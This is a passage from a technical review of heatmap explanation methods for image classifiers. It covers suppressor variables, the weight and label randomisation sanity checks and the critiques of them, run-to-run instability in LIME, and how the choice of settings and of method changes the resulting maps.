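Several of these difficulties vanish if the classifier is a weighted sum, because its weights then describe its behaviour completely. Even so, a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from them. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study an example that goes back to Stefan Haufe and colleagues in 2014. The label $y$ equals a signal $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. There are two measurements:

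$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Here $n$ is noise that has nothing to do with $z$. One can think of $x_1$ as the brightness of an object, which depends on its class and on the lighting, and of $x_2$ as the brightness of the background, which depends on the lighting alone. The background says nothing about the class, and a classifier that saw only $x_2$ would do no better than chance. But subtracting it removes the noise:

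$$f = x_1 - x_2 = z + n - n = z = y$$

The perfect classifier gives $x_2$ a weight of $-1$. A feature like this, unrelated to the label but useful in combination with another, is a suppressor variable. For an image with $z = 1$ and $n = 2$, so that $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, the methods give:

| Method | Object, $x_1$ | Background, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion or LIME, all with zero as fill value | 3 | −2 |
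| Covariance of each feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for a more general version, in which the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. They also show that measuring the loss of accuracy when features are removed assigns importance to the suppressor, so a deletion test would not reveal that the heatmap is wrong. The methods that assign the suppressor exactly zero importance, such as the covariance in the last row, use statistics of the training data rather than the model alone.

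Whether the heatmaps are wrong depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the label, and by that definition crediting $x_2$ is an error. One can reply that the weight correctly describes the model. If someone puts a lamp behind the object and $x_2$ rises by 1, the score falls by 1 and the prediction may flip. Han and colleagues support this reply with their standard that a good explanation method should be able to recover the classifier when it is linear. The covariance, $(1, 0)$, fails that standard because it is not the classifier. A heatmap that is faithful to the model must also mark the background here. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) accepts that methods based on a model's weights will do this.

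The reply is right about what the heatmap shows, but a developer can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A developer who sees the background highlighted will probably suspect that the classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the grass in photographs of dogs, and may remove the background from the training images. If the background was a suppressor, removing it makes the classifier worse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) therefore argues that methods which assign importance to suppressors cannot answer questions about confounding. Nobody knows how common the problem is in photographs. The proofs cover only a linear model with two features, and real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the label.

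The two cases call for different remedies. Training a second classifier on the backgrounds alone can help tell them apart without a heatmap. If this classifier beats chance on new images from the same source, the background carries information about the label. Otherwise, the first classifier may be using the background only to correct for something else.

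## Randomisation tests: does the heatmap depend on what the model learned?

A heatmap can only help people find a shortcut or a suppressor if it depends on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues designed two experiments to check this. Each destroys something the network learned and compares the heatmaps from before and after. A big advantage of this approach is that it works without knowing which pixels the network really uses, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

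### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The weight test has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

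Cascading randomisation has a variant in which the experimenter scrambles one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier that they scrambled in 17 stages, and on small networks for handwritten digits and for pictures of clothing. The results were the same whether they drew the random weights from a bell-shaped or a flat distribution.

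The label test shuffles the training labels instead of randomising the weights, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled a 7. The experimenter trains a new network of the same design until it reproduces the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. It can only do this by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The experimenter then compares this network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on the digit and clothing images.

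They also checked how their similarity measures score unrelated maps. When they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, the scores were within 0.002 of zero on all four measures: rank correlation with and without signs, SSIM, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions (HOG). But noise is an easy baseline to beat, since two maps may resemble each other simply because they are of the same photograph. Much of the later argument is about this problem.

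### Which heatmaps changed

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, and the highlighted area breaks up |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit as positive |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Still looks like the object, but the signs are scrambled | Still looks like the digit, but many signs change |

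Randomising the model's weights hardly changed the Guided Grad-CAM heatmap, which includes the guided backpropagation map. Randomising single layers gave similar results. The guided backpropagation result is consistent with the proof that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs its input.

Integrated Gradients is the most instructive case. In its maps of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception had been randomised. Someone comparing the maps from before and after would probably have said that the explanation had survived, and SSIM and the absolute-value rank correlation would also have indicated that the maps were similar. Only the signed rank correlation showed the change, falling to about zero.

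This happens because an Integrated Gradients score is the pixel's difference from the baseline multiplied by an average slope, and scrambling the weights changes only the slope. If a handwritten digit's strokes cover a fifth of the image and the background and baseline are exactly zero, every background pixel scores zero for any network. The top fifth of pixels by absolute score are therefore the strokes for any two networks with non-zero slopes there, so the top-pixel overlap is 1. If the two networks' slopes are unrelated, the signs of the stroke pixels' scores agree only about half the time.

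Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by leaving out the first factor. On an Inception network, maps without it looked random from the third scrambled layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the ordinary version. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero with or without the factor. They repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences by sentiment, and both versions changed immediately. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers with no visible pattern, and the software adds up the scores over that list, so the input has no outline that could appear in the map.

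Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare their maps with and without the multiplication. This takes little effort and is worth doing, though the maps without the multiplication no longer satisfy completeness.

### The edge detector

An edge detector uses neither the network nor the labels, so it would fail both randomisation tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with heatmaps for Inception v3, and those from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. The detector's lines can also fall on exactly the features that a person would expect to matter, such as a bird's beak. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a viewer who takes the lines for an explanation risks confirmation bias.

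They also show how a network can produce edges without having learned anything. Take a network that slides one three-by-three filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Let $a_q$ be 1 if the filter's response at position $q$ is positive or zero, and 0 otherwise. For a pixel $p$ away from the border, let $N(p)$ be the block of nine positions centred on $p$, and let $w_{q \to p}$ be the weight that the filter gives to pixel $p$ when it sits at $q$. The gradient at $p$ is then

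$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{q \to p}$$

This formula depends only on which of the nine neighbouring positions are active, and the pixel's brightness does not appear in it. Inside an even area, the nine positions are usually all active or all inactive, but at an edge the pattern changes.

A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Suppose the filter computes twice the left neighbour, plus the pixel itself, minus twice the right neighbour, and the row steps from brightness 1 to brightness 3 and is even on both sides:

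| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter active | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 throughout both uniform areas, although one is three times as bright as the other, and it fluctuates only near the step. The filter's weights are arbitrary. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

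A heatmap that looks like the output of an edge detector may still pass a randomisation test, though the resemblance is a reason to run one. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that searches for the set of pixels that preserves a network's output, and its maps can resemble edge drawings. After the network was completely randomised, the new maps for 100 ImageNet images had a correlation of only 0.28 with the originals, and the regions they selected overlapped by 4%.

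### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a trained network and a random one may produce the same heatmap for a legitimate reason. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both networks respond to it, and correct maps for the two would look alike. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

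They put the objection in the language of causal inference. The task affects which images the experimenter looks at as well as what the trained network has learned, so it confounds the comparison between trained and random networks. The remedy is to average over several tasks $t$. With $E(x; M)$ for the heatmap of image $x$ from network $M$, $M_t$ for the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ for the random network, the effect of training on the map is

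$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

The original experiment corresponds to using only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the digit images and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit.
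- They placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

In all three cases, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the photograph pairs, both methods marked the espresso and left out the baboon when applied to the trained network, while maps from the random network covered both pictures.

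These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to training. They do not show that it responds enough on ordinary tasks, and the evidence is a set of example maps compared by eye. The objection also does not explain why gradient maps changed in the original study, which made them from the same images and networks. If two correct maps of a digit ought to look alike, the gradient maps should have stayed the same too.

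### Noise, layer order and the choice of measure

One possible answer is that gradient maps changed because they are noisy. The proof about noise and SSIM in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder and colleagues, implies that noisy maps have an advantage in the test. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suspect that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier.

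*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) summarises two further objections by Binder and colleagues. The first is that the original study rescaled each map by its smallest and largest values, which a few extreme pixels can determine. Dividing by the root of the mean squared score would be more stable. The second concerns the order in which layers are randomised. While only the top layers are random, the trained layers below still pass on the same features, and strong activations there can still dominate the response. Many networks also have connections that skip layers and carry features past the randomised part. With Grad-CAM, for example, if the randomised layers all lie above the layer it reads, the feature maps stay exactly the same, and the new map can be bright only where at least one of them is non-zero. A faithful map might therefore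 change only a little at first.

A crop-disease study shows how much the depth of scrambling can matter. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports the following rank correlations with the original maps, averaged over 40 images of apple leaves:

| Scrambled so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
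| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, and that its good scores for locating diseased spots should be read with this in mind. This conclusion seems right after two steps of randomisation, but after complete randomisation the two methods' results are close. The results are consistent with SmoothGrad drawing mainly on the earlier layers, which is a different fault from ignoring the network altogether.

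Hedström and colleagues propose two new versions of the test. The smoothed version deals with noise. It adds small random disturbances $\eta_i$ to the image, computes a map for each of $N$ disturbed copies, and compares the averages:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i E(x+\eta_i; f),\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i E(x+\eta_i; \hat f)\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the trained network, $\hat f$ the scrambled one and $\rho$ a similarity measure. They recommend 50 copies and scramble the layers from the bottom up. As the noise explanation predicts, the SSIM of the gradient-based methods rose most, while that of guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise of the kind that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

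The other version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, with a share $p_b$ in bin $b$, computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

$$q_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps from the trained and the random network. If 70% of the scores in $e$ fall in one of four bins and 10% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If scrambling the network spreads the scores evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the test score is 0.47.

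On this version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the original finding. No method was best on all four combinations of network and data, and maps of random numbers did not always rank last. The formula also misses some changes, because entropy does not depend on where the scores are. A map that moves from the dog to the cat without changing its values gets a test score of zero, the same as a map that has not changed. A map that becomes completely uniform gets −1, although it has changed about as much as it could.

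Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests by checking whether the results stay stable under harmless disturbances and change under destructive ones. All three versions averaged between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. The new versions were usually a little better than the original, but none is reliable enough to support a ranking of heatmap methods. The evidence is stronger for the rough finding that all ten methods' heatmaps changed to some extent when the network was scrambled, and that some changed far less than others.

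### Maps for two classes from the same network

A map can respond to the weights and still be nearly the same for every class. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tests for this without randomising anything. For each image, it makes one map for the network's most probable class and another for the runner-up, takes the top 5% of pixels in each, and computes the share of these pixels that the two maps have in common. Two random selections of the same size would share about 5% of their pixels. A method passes if its median share is significantly below 50%, which is a lenient threshold.

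They applied the test to Grad-CAM and four related methods on four ImageNet networks, using up to 1,000 correctly classified images for each. Of the 20 combinations of method and network, 10 failed. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. On that network, all five methods passed when the map came from the final convolutional layer, but four failed when it came from the normalisation layer just after it. Knowing that a map was made with Grad-CAM is therefore not enough to tell whether it depends on the class.

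This need not contradict the original demonstration, in which Grad-CAM marked the cat for one class and the dog for the other, because that photograph contained two animals. Here the runner-up is often a class similar to the winner. If the top two classes are husky and malamute, the same head may well be evidence for both. So a failure does not prove that the map is wrong about why the network predicted husky, only that the map is no use for explaining why it predicted husky rather than malamute.

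Williamson and colleagues offer a method for the second question, which they also named CASE. It takes Grad-CAM's gradient for the winning class and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of three classes the network often confuses with that class. CASE passed on all four networks. However, pixels that separate two classes need not be the ones that matter most for the prediction, and covering CASE's top pixels did not generally lower the network's confidence more than covering Grad-CAM's did. On VGG, two of the older methods did significantly better.

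### How papers in 2026 use the tests

Randomisation is now a routine check for new methods, but the details vary so much that "passed the sanity check" can mean different things.

The 2018 study did not include LIME, but *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied complete randomisation to it and to KernelSHAP, a close relative that weights the masked copies differently. On two of the networks, the rank correlation with the original maps was low, so the scores had changed, but the HOG correlation was still about 0.86. LIME cuts the image into superpixels before it runs the network, so randomisation does not move the borders between patches, and even a LIME map of an untrained network will have patches that follow the outline of the object. On a fully randomised ResNet-50, the output no longer depended on the superpixels, so the maps were constant, and the paper counts their similarity as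 zero by convention.

Cosine similarity has a different weakness. It treats each map as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists, so any two maps whose values all lie between 0.9 and 1.1 score at least 0.98, however unrelated they are. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) studied a compact classifier with a built-in heatmap. After complete randomisation, the heatmap's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.96, but its top 10% of patches overlapped the original top 10% by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

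Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, re-initialised only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16. Maps from deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, still had a rank correlation of 0.999 with the originals. The objection about layer order does not explain this result, since the same change brought the other seven standard maps down to between 0.08 and 0.42. SSIM was again misleading: deconvolution scored 0.48 and Integrated Gradients 0.58, which makes deconvolution look like the more responsive of the two. One of Zimmermann and Loho's own new methods, SplitLRP, also failed. It stayed at about 1.00, which they attribute to very large gradients in the earlier layers that mask changes in the last ones.

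*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers of each network. That is more than half of an 18-layer network but a small part of a very deep one, so the results are hard to compare between model sizes. The paper also adds a test that shuffles the image's pixels and counts a changed map as a pass. An edge detector would easily pass this test, because shuffling the pixels moves all the edges.

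In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to read hand signs, then scrambled the weights of its classifier and final stage. The Grad-CAM maps, which had marked the signing hand, became an almost uniform haze, and Ahmed and Syfullah judged by eye that Grad-CAM had passed the test. However, a large change was almost certain, because Grad-CAM built the maps by adding up feature maps from that same final stage, and scrambling the stage replaces those feature maps.

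### What a fail and a pass allow

Adebayo and colleagues see a failed test as revealing an invariance, a change that doesn't affect the map. Whether this matters depends on what the map is used for. They trained a network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same architecture with random weights. A radiologist cannot use such a map to find out which features the trained network relies on, and an engineer cannot use it to check whether retraining has removed a fault. Someone might still use it to learn about the architecture, which the two versions share.

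Similar heatmaps from a trained and a randomised network are not always enough to reject a method. If both networks respond to the only object in the picture, or the similarity comes from superpixel borders, the picture or the measure may explain the result. The case against the method is stronger if the two networks should rely on different regions for the task, all of one network's layers have been randomised, and the heatmaps are similar on more than one measure.

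Passing these tests supports a much weaker conclusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting heatmaps, calls both tests necessary but not sufficient. If a method passes, a version that flips all its heatmaps from left to right also passes with the same scores, because flipping both maps in a comparison doesn't change their rank correlation or top-pixel overlap. The flipped method passes even though it points to the wrong side of every image, because the tests compare heatmaps only with each other and don't check how the network responds when the image changes.

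For the sign-language network, the collapsed maps suggest that Grad-CAM's focus on the hand comes from the learned weights, not from the edges in the photograph. Testing whether the network recognises the sign by the hand requires altering the hand and checking whether the network's answer changes.

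## Explaining the same prediction twice: sampling, settings and choice of method

A heatmap can change even when the network and the image stay the same, because the method uses random numbers or because someone chose a different setting or method. More computation reduces only the variation from random numbers.

### How far apart two LIME runs can be

LIME estimates its coefficients from a random sample of masked copies, so two runs on the same image usually give different coefficients. Regression theory predicts roughly how different. Suppose LIME makes $M$ copies and keeps each superpixel visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. Write the score of copy $i$ as

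$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij} + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is what the best linear model leaves unexplained, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimate for superpixel $j$ then differs from the value that infinitely many copies would give by about

$$\hat\beta_j - \beta_j \approx \frac{\sum_i (z_{ij}-p)\,e_i}{\sum_i (z_{ij}-p)^2}$$

Each term $(z_{ij}-p)^2$ averages $p(1-p)$, so the denominator is close to $Mp(1-p)$. The numerator has a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$. Dividing one by the other gives the standard error:

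$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M\,p(1-p)}}$$

Take $\sigma = 0.2$ and $p = 0.5$, and two superpixels whose true coefficients are 0.02 apart. The error in their difference is $\sqrt2$ times the error in each, which leads to these chances of a wrong ranking:

| Masked copies | Standard error | One run ranks the pair wrongly | Two runs disagree about the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 36% | 46% |
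| 1,000 | 0.013 | 13% | 23% |
| 4,300 | 0.006 | 1% | 2% |

With 100 copies, two runs agree on this pair about half the time. Because the classifier is deterministic, the residual $e_i$ comes from interactions between superpixels, such as two patches that can substitute for each other. LIME's explanations therefore vary most between runs where a linear model fits worst.

The formula also underestimates the standard error, because it assumes equal weights and far more copies than superpixels. Estimating $d$ coefficients uses up roughly $d$ of the copies, so using $M-d$ in place of $M$ is more accurate. With 100 copies and 50 superpixels, this raises the standard error from 0.04 to about 0.057.

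Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, explained predictions for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each cut into about 49 segments. Their score is higher when removing a map's lowest-ranked pixels preserves the prediction and removing its highest-ranked pixels does not. With 50 random masks, barely more than the number of segments, LIME's regression scored 6.8%, while averaging the classifier's scores for the copies in which a segment was visible gave 16.0%. With 400 masks, the regression was slightly ahead, at 24.1% against 22.9%.

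### Repeated runs on real images

*GLIME* reports much worse instability than the formula suggests. When LIME was run with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet images, the top 20 superpixels from two runs on the same image had an average overlap of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies.

However, these runs used the Euclidean distance between each copy and the original, but kept the kernel width of 0.25 that the software uses with cosine distance. With Euclidean distance, each additional hidden superpixel divides the weight by about nine million ($e^{16}$). For an image with 20 superpixels, a half-hidden copy therefore has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, compared with 0.50 with cosine distance. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes all the coefficients towards zero, and $R^2$ was indeed close to zero. The overlap of 0.4 is therefore a reason to be wary of this combination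 of settings, but is little evidence about LIME with cosine distance. Runs without the weights, or with a wider kernel, were more stable.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of superpixels affects repeatability. They trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 types, then repeatedly explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared quickshift with SLIC, an algorithm that makes more compact patches, and with boxes that text-recognition software draws around the writing.

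| Superpixels | Rank correlation between runs | $R^2$ of the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Repeatability fell as the number of segments grew. This makes sense because a finer segmentation divides the same evidence among more coefficients, which shrinks the gaps between them. The table also shows that greater repeatability does not guarantee a closer fit. SLIC's maps were much more repeatable than quickshift's, but its linear model reproduced the classifier's scores less well.

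### What the remedies fix

Some remedies only measure how much explanations vary between runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), by Visani and colleagues, counts explanations from repeated runs as stable if they are statistically equal. A low index shows that more masks are needed, but it does not make any single map better. Drawing more masks also takes time. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that running the classifier takes up most of LIME's computing time, so the obvious way to speed it up is to use fewer masked copies of the image, which makes repeated explanations less consistent.

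The number of copies needed is hard to guess in advance. In *S-LIME* (2021), Zhou, Hooker and Wang explained one prediction from a table of breast-cancer measurements 100 times, and only three features appeared in every explanation. They use a hypothesis test to decide how many copies are enough, which can be a large number. In the example above, limiting the risk of misranking two superpixels to 1% takes about 4,300 copies if their coefficients are 0.02 apart, and four times as many if they are 0.01 apart. If the coefficients are equal, no number of copies can determine their order. The test controls sampling error, but the result still depends on the superpixels, the fill value and the kernel.

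DLIME replaces LIME's random masks with clusters of training data. It finds the cluster nearest to the case being explained and fits a linear model to its members, so the result is identical every time. Fixing LIME's random seed would also make every run identical, but it would not make the coefficients more accurate. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that DLIME may approximate the classifier badly where training examples are scarce. DLIME is also harder to apply to photographs, because the same pixel position may show an ear in one picture and grass in the next.

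*GLIME* proposes to build the weights into the random draw, so that every copy counts equally. At a kernel width of 0.25, its top-20 overlap was 0.95 with 128 copies. The paper's formula keeps each superpixel visible with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\nu^2})$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width, so a width of 0.25 hides each superpixel in about one of every nine million copies. Nearly all runs of 128 copies would then hide nothing, and maps made without hiding anything can agree perfectly while containing no information about the classifier. At a width of 1, which hides about 27% of the superpixels, the overlap was 0.53 with 128 copies and 0.73 with 1,024.

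A different sampling scheme is meant to produce more copies that resemble the original image. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* found that, for a photograph a network classified as a hyena with 99% confidence, LIME's coefficients became smaller and more alike as the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 200. This happened because the half-hidden copies received nearly the same scores. The proposed method picks a new probability between 0 and 1 for each copy, keeps each superpixel visible with that probability, and reweights the copies to correct for the change in sampling.

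On 150 ImageNet images, the new maps had more contrast and the linear models fitted better on average, but noise can also produce both effects. With 200 superpixels, the correction gives most copies so little weight that 1,000 copies carry about as much information as 125 equally weighted ones, fewer than the number of coefficients.

### Settings that more sampling cannot average away

More perturbed copies bring LIME closer to a fixed answer, but that answer depends partly on the superpixels. Many of the documents studied by Telnoff and colleagues carry an identification code that reveals the document type, and earlier studies had found that networks rely on it. When LIME used text boxes, it ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. When it used SLIC superpixels on the same 15, it ranked the code in the top five in only five documents, and the code's average rank in the other ten was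 about 39.

An analyst who saw only the SLIC maps would probably have missed the shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues think the patches were too coarse and mixed the code with blank paper. Another possible reason is that SLIC split the code between several patches and the network needed only part of it. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because it includes only documents where the code had ranked first with text boxes.

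Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, used 1,735 ImageNet images to compare how LIME's random seed and number of superpixels affect its maps. They scored the maps by insertion, which restores the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the prediction recovers. The average score varied 130 times as much when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the seed. The ratio is likely to be much smaller for a single image, because averaging over many images cancels most of the random error from the seed but not a systematic shift from the number of superpixels.

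Pihlgren and Främling reached a similar conclusion by swapping the parts of several methods. Moving LIME from a grid to SLIC segments raised its average score from 15.0% to 17.4%. When they kept the grid and replaced LIME's calculation with that of any of three other methods, the score changed by at most 0.8 percentage points. Neither SLIC nor a grid is a safe default, because SLIC did better on photographs, but a coarse grid gave more repeatable maps and a better linear fit on documents.

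Occlusion normally has no random step, but its map depends heavily on the size of the square that covers part of the image. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black image 224 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels across, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because they left enough of the ball visible. When the ball was 19 pixels across, large squares produced highlighted areas bigger than the ball.

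The highlighted area is larger than the object because the square covers at least part of the object at many positions. Along one direction, a square $p$ pixels wide overlaps an object $s$ pixels wide at $s+p-1$ positions and covers it completely at $p-s+1$. For the small ball and a 53-pixel square, that is 71 and 35 positions, so the highlighted area will be 35 to 71 pixels wide, depending on how much of the ball the square must cover before the score falls.

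Even a one-pixel change in the size of the square had some effect. Maps made with squares of 52, 53 and 54 pixels looked almost the same, with an SSIM close to 1, but the error in locating the object varied by about 10% of its average.

The stride, the distance the square moves each time, determines how many positions the map samples. On the same image, a 29-pixel square visits 66 × 66 positions with a stride of 3, but only 7 × 7 with a stride of 29. At the larger stride, two neighbouring squares may each cover half of a small object without either hiding enough of it to lower the score.

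LIME's explanations also depend on the colour used to fill hidden superpixels. *GLIME* compared six fills: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the superpixel's own mean colour. With more than 2,000 perturbed copies, explanations made with two different fills had the same top superpixel less than 70% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be sampling error, since runs with the same fill also differed.

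In Integrated Gradients, the baseline plays the same role. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, cite a 2020 study by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee for the finding that its maps shift meaningfully with the baseline. A weighted sum of pixels shows how large the shift can be. Suppose two pixels both have a weight of 1, and their brightness is 0.2 and 0.9 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1:

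| Baseline | Dark pixel (0.2) | Bright pixel (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| White | −0.8 | −0.1 |

With a black baseline, both pixels count in favour of the class and the bright one matters more, whereas with a white baseline, both count against it and the dark one matters more. Both maps are exact and satisfy completeness, so computing the integral with more steps would not make them agree. Expected Gradients averages over many baselines taken from the data. This removes the dependence on a single colour, but the map then explains how the image differs from a typical one, which may not be what the user wants to know.

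### Covered images can be unlike anything in the training data

Training sets rarely include photographs with half their patches painted over. *GLIME* reports that on ImageNet, if each image is treated as a list of pixel values, the distance between LIME's partly painted-over copies and the original is about 70% of the original's length. Training adjusts the network to give sensible scores on images like those in the training set, so its scores on these copies may not mean much.

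The score can fall because the covered region contained evidence for the class or because the covering itself affected the network. A classifier with a class for televisions might classify a black rectangle on a lawn as a television screen, and the probability of "dog" could fall even if the grass under the rectangle did not matter. Occlusion and LIME record only the total change. Deletion tests have the same problem.

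No fill avoids this completely. A blur has softer edges but may leave enough of the object for the network to recognise, and the mean colour can have a similar effect. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* gives an example with masked copies of a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Their scores mostly stayed high when the fill was the mean colour, but covered the whole range when it was black. Inpainting, in which software fills the masked area with plausible content, can look more natural, but the heatmap then also depends on what the software added.

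Repeating the explanation with several fills helps show whether the result depends on the fill. If a region is important with only one of them, that fill is a likely cause. If the region is important with black, white and mean colour, one particular colour is less likely to be the cause, but all three fills still create flat patches with artificial edges.

### When methods disagree

People who apply several heatmap methods to one prediction often get different explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 said they had run into disagreements. Most considered two explanations to disagree if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Only one thought importance values could be compared directly between methods.

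Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of an 18-layer network on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and gave the same sign to 92% of the top features. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two unrelated maps would have.

These two figures are hard to compare. LIME and KernelSHAP both used the dataset's own outlines of objects as superpixels, which usually divide a photograph into just a few regions, so agreement was much easier than with a hundred quickshift patches. The correlation between the gradient methods was calculated over every pixel. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this difference in level of detail may explain much of the gap. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, which SmoothGrad does not, so their pixel rankings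 should differ even if both highlight the same object. The study did not test whether the maps agree better when the scores are added up within each region.

Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. As with the two redundant patches, their explanations may be correct answers to different questions, and the user has to decide which question matters.

Few practitioners seem to choose in this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which one they would rely on. The explanations concerned a network that predicts criminal risk scores from seven facts about a defendant, so the results may not carry over to images. The participants' reasons fell into three main groups:

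- In 33% of cases, they thought one method was better in general, for instance because of its theory or because it was newer.
- In 32%, one explanation matched their intuition better.
- In 23%, they said that LIME or SHAP suits data in tables.

Choosing the map that matches intuition is especially risky with heatmaps, because people would tend to reject a map that correctly reveals the classifier's use of a shortcut. Of the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way of resolving them. Only two suggested measuring something such as faithfulness.

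*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable setting for how much. This could help someone who is still building a classifier. It does not help with a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different model, and although the methods may agree about the new model, that does not settle why the old one made its prediction. Agreement also does not guarantee faithfulness, since two methods that share a fill value or a set of superpixels can make the same mistake.

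## Small changes to the image that leave the decision unchanged

Two images of the same scene are rarely identical, because the camera moves by a few pixels, the light changes or software compresses the file. These differences usually leave the classifier's label unchanged. Ideally the heatmap would stay the same too, but between 2017 and 2019 several groups of researchers found that it often changes.

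### Early findings

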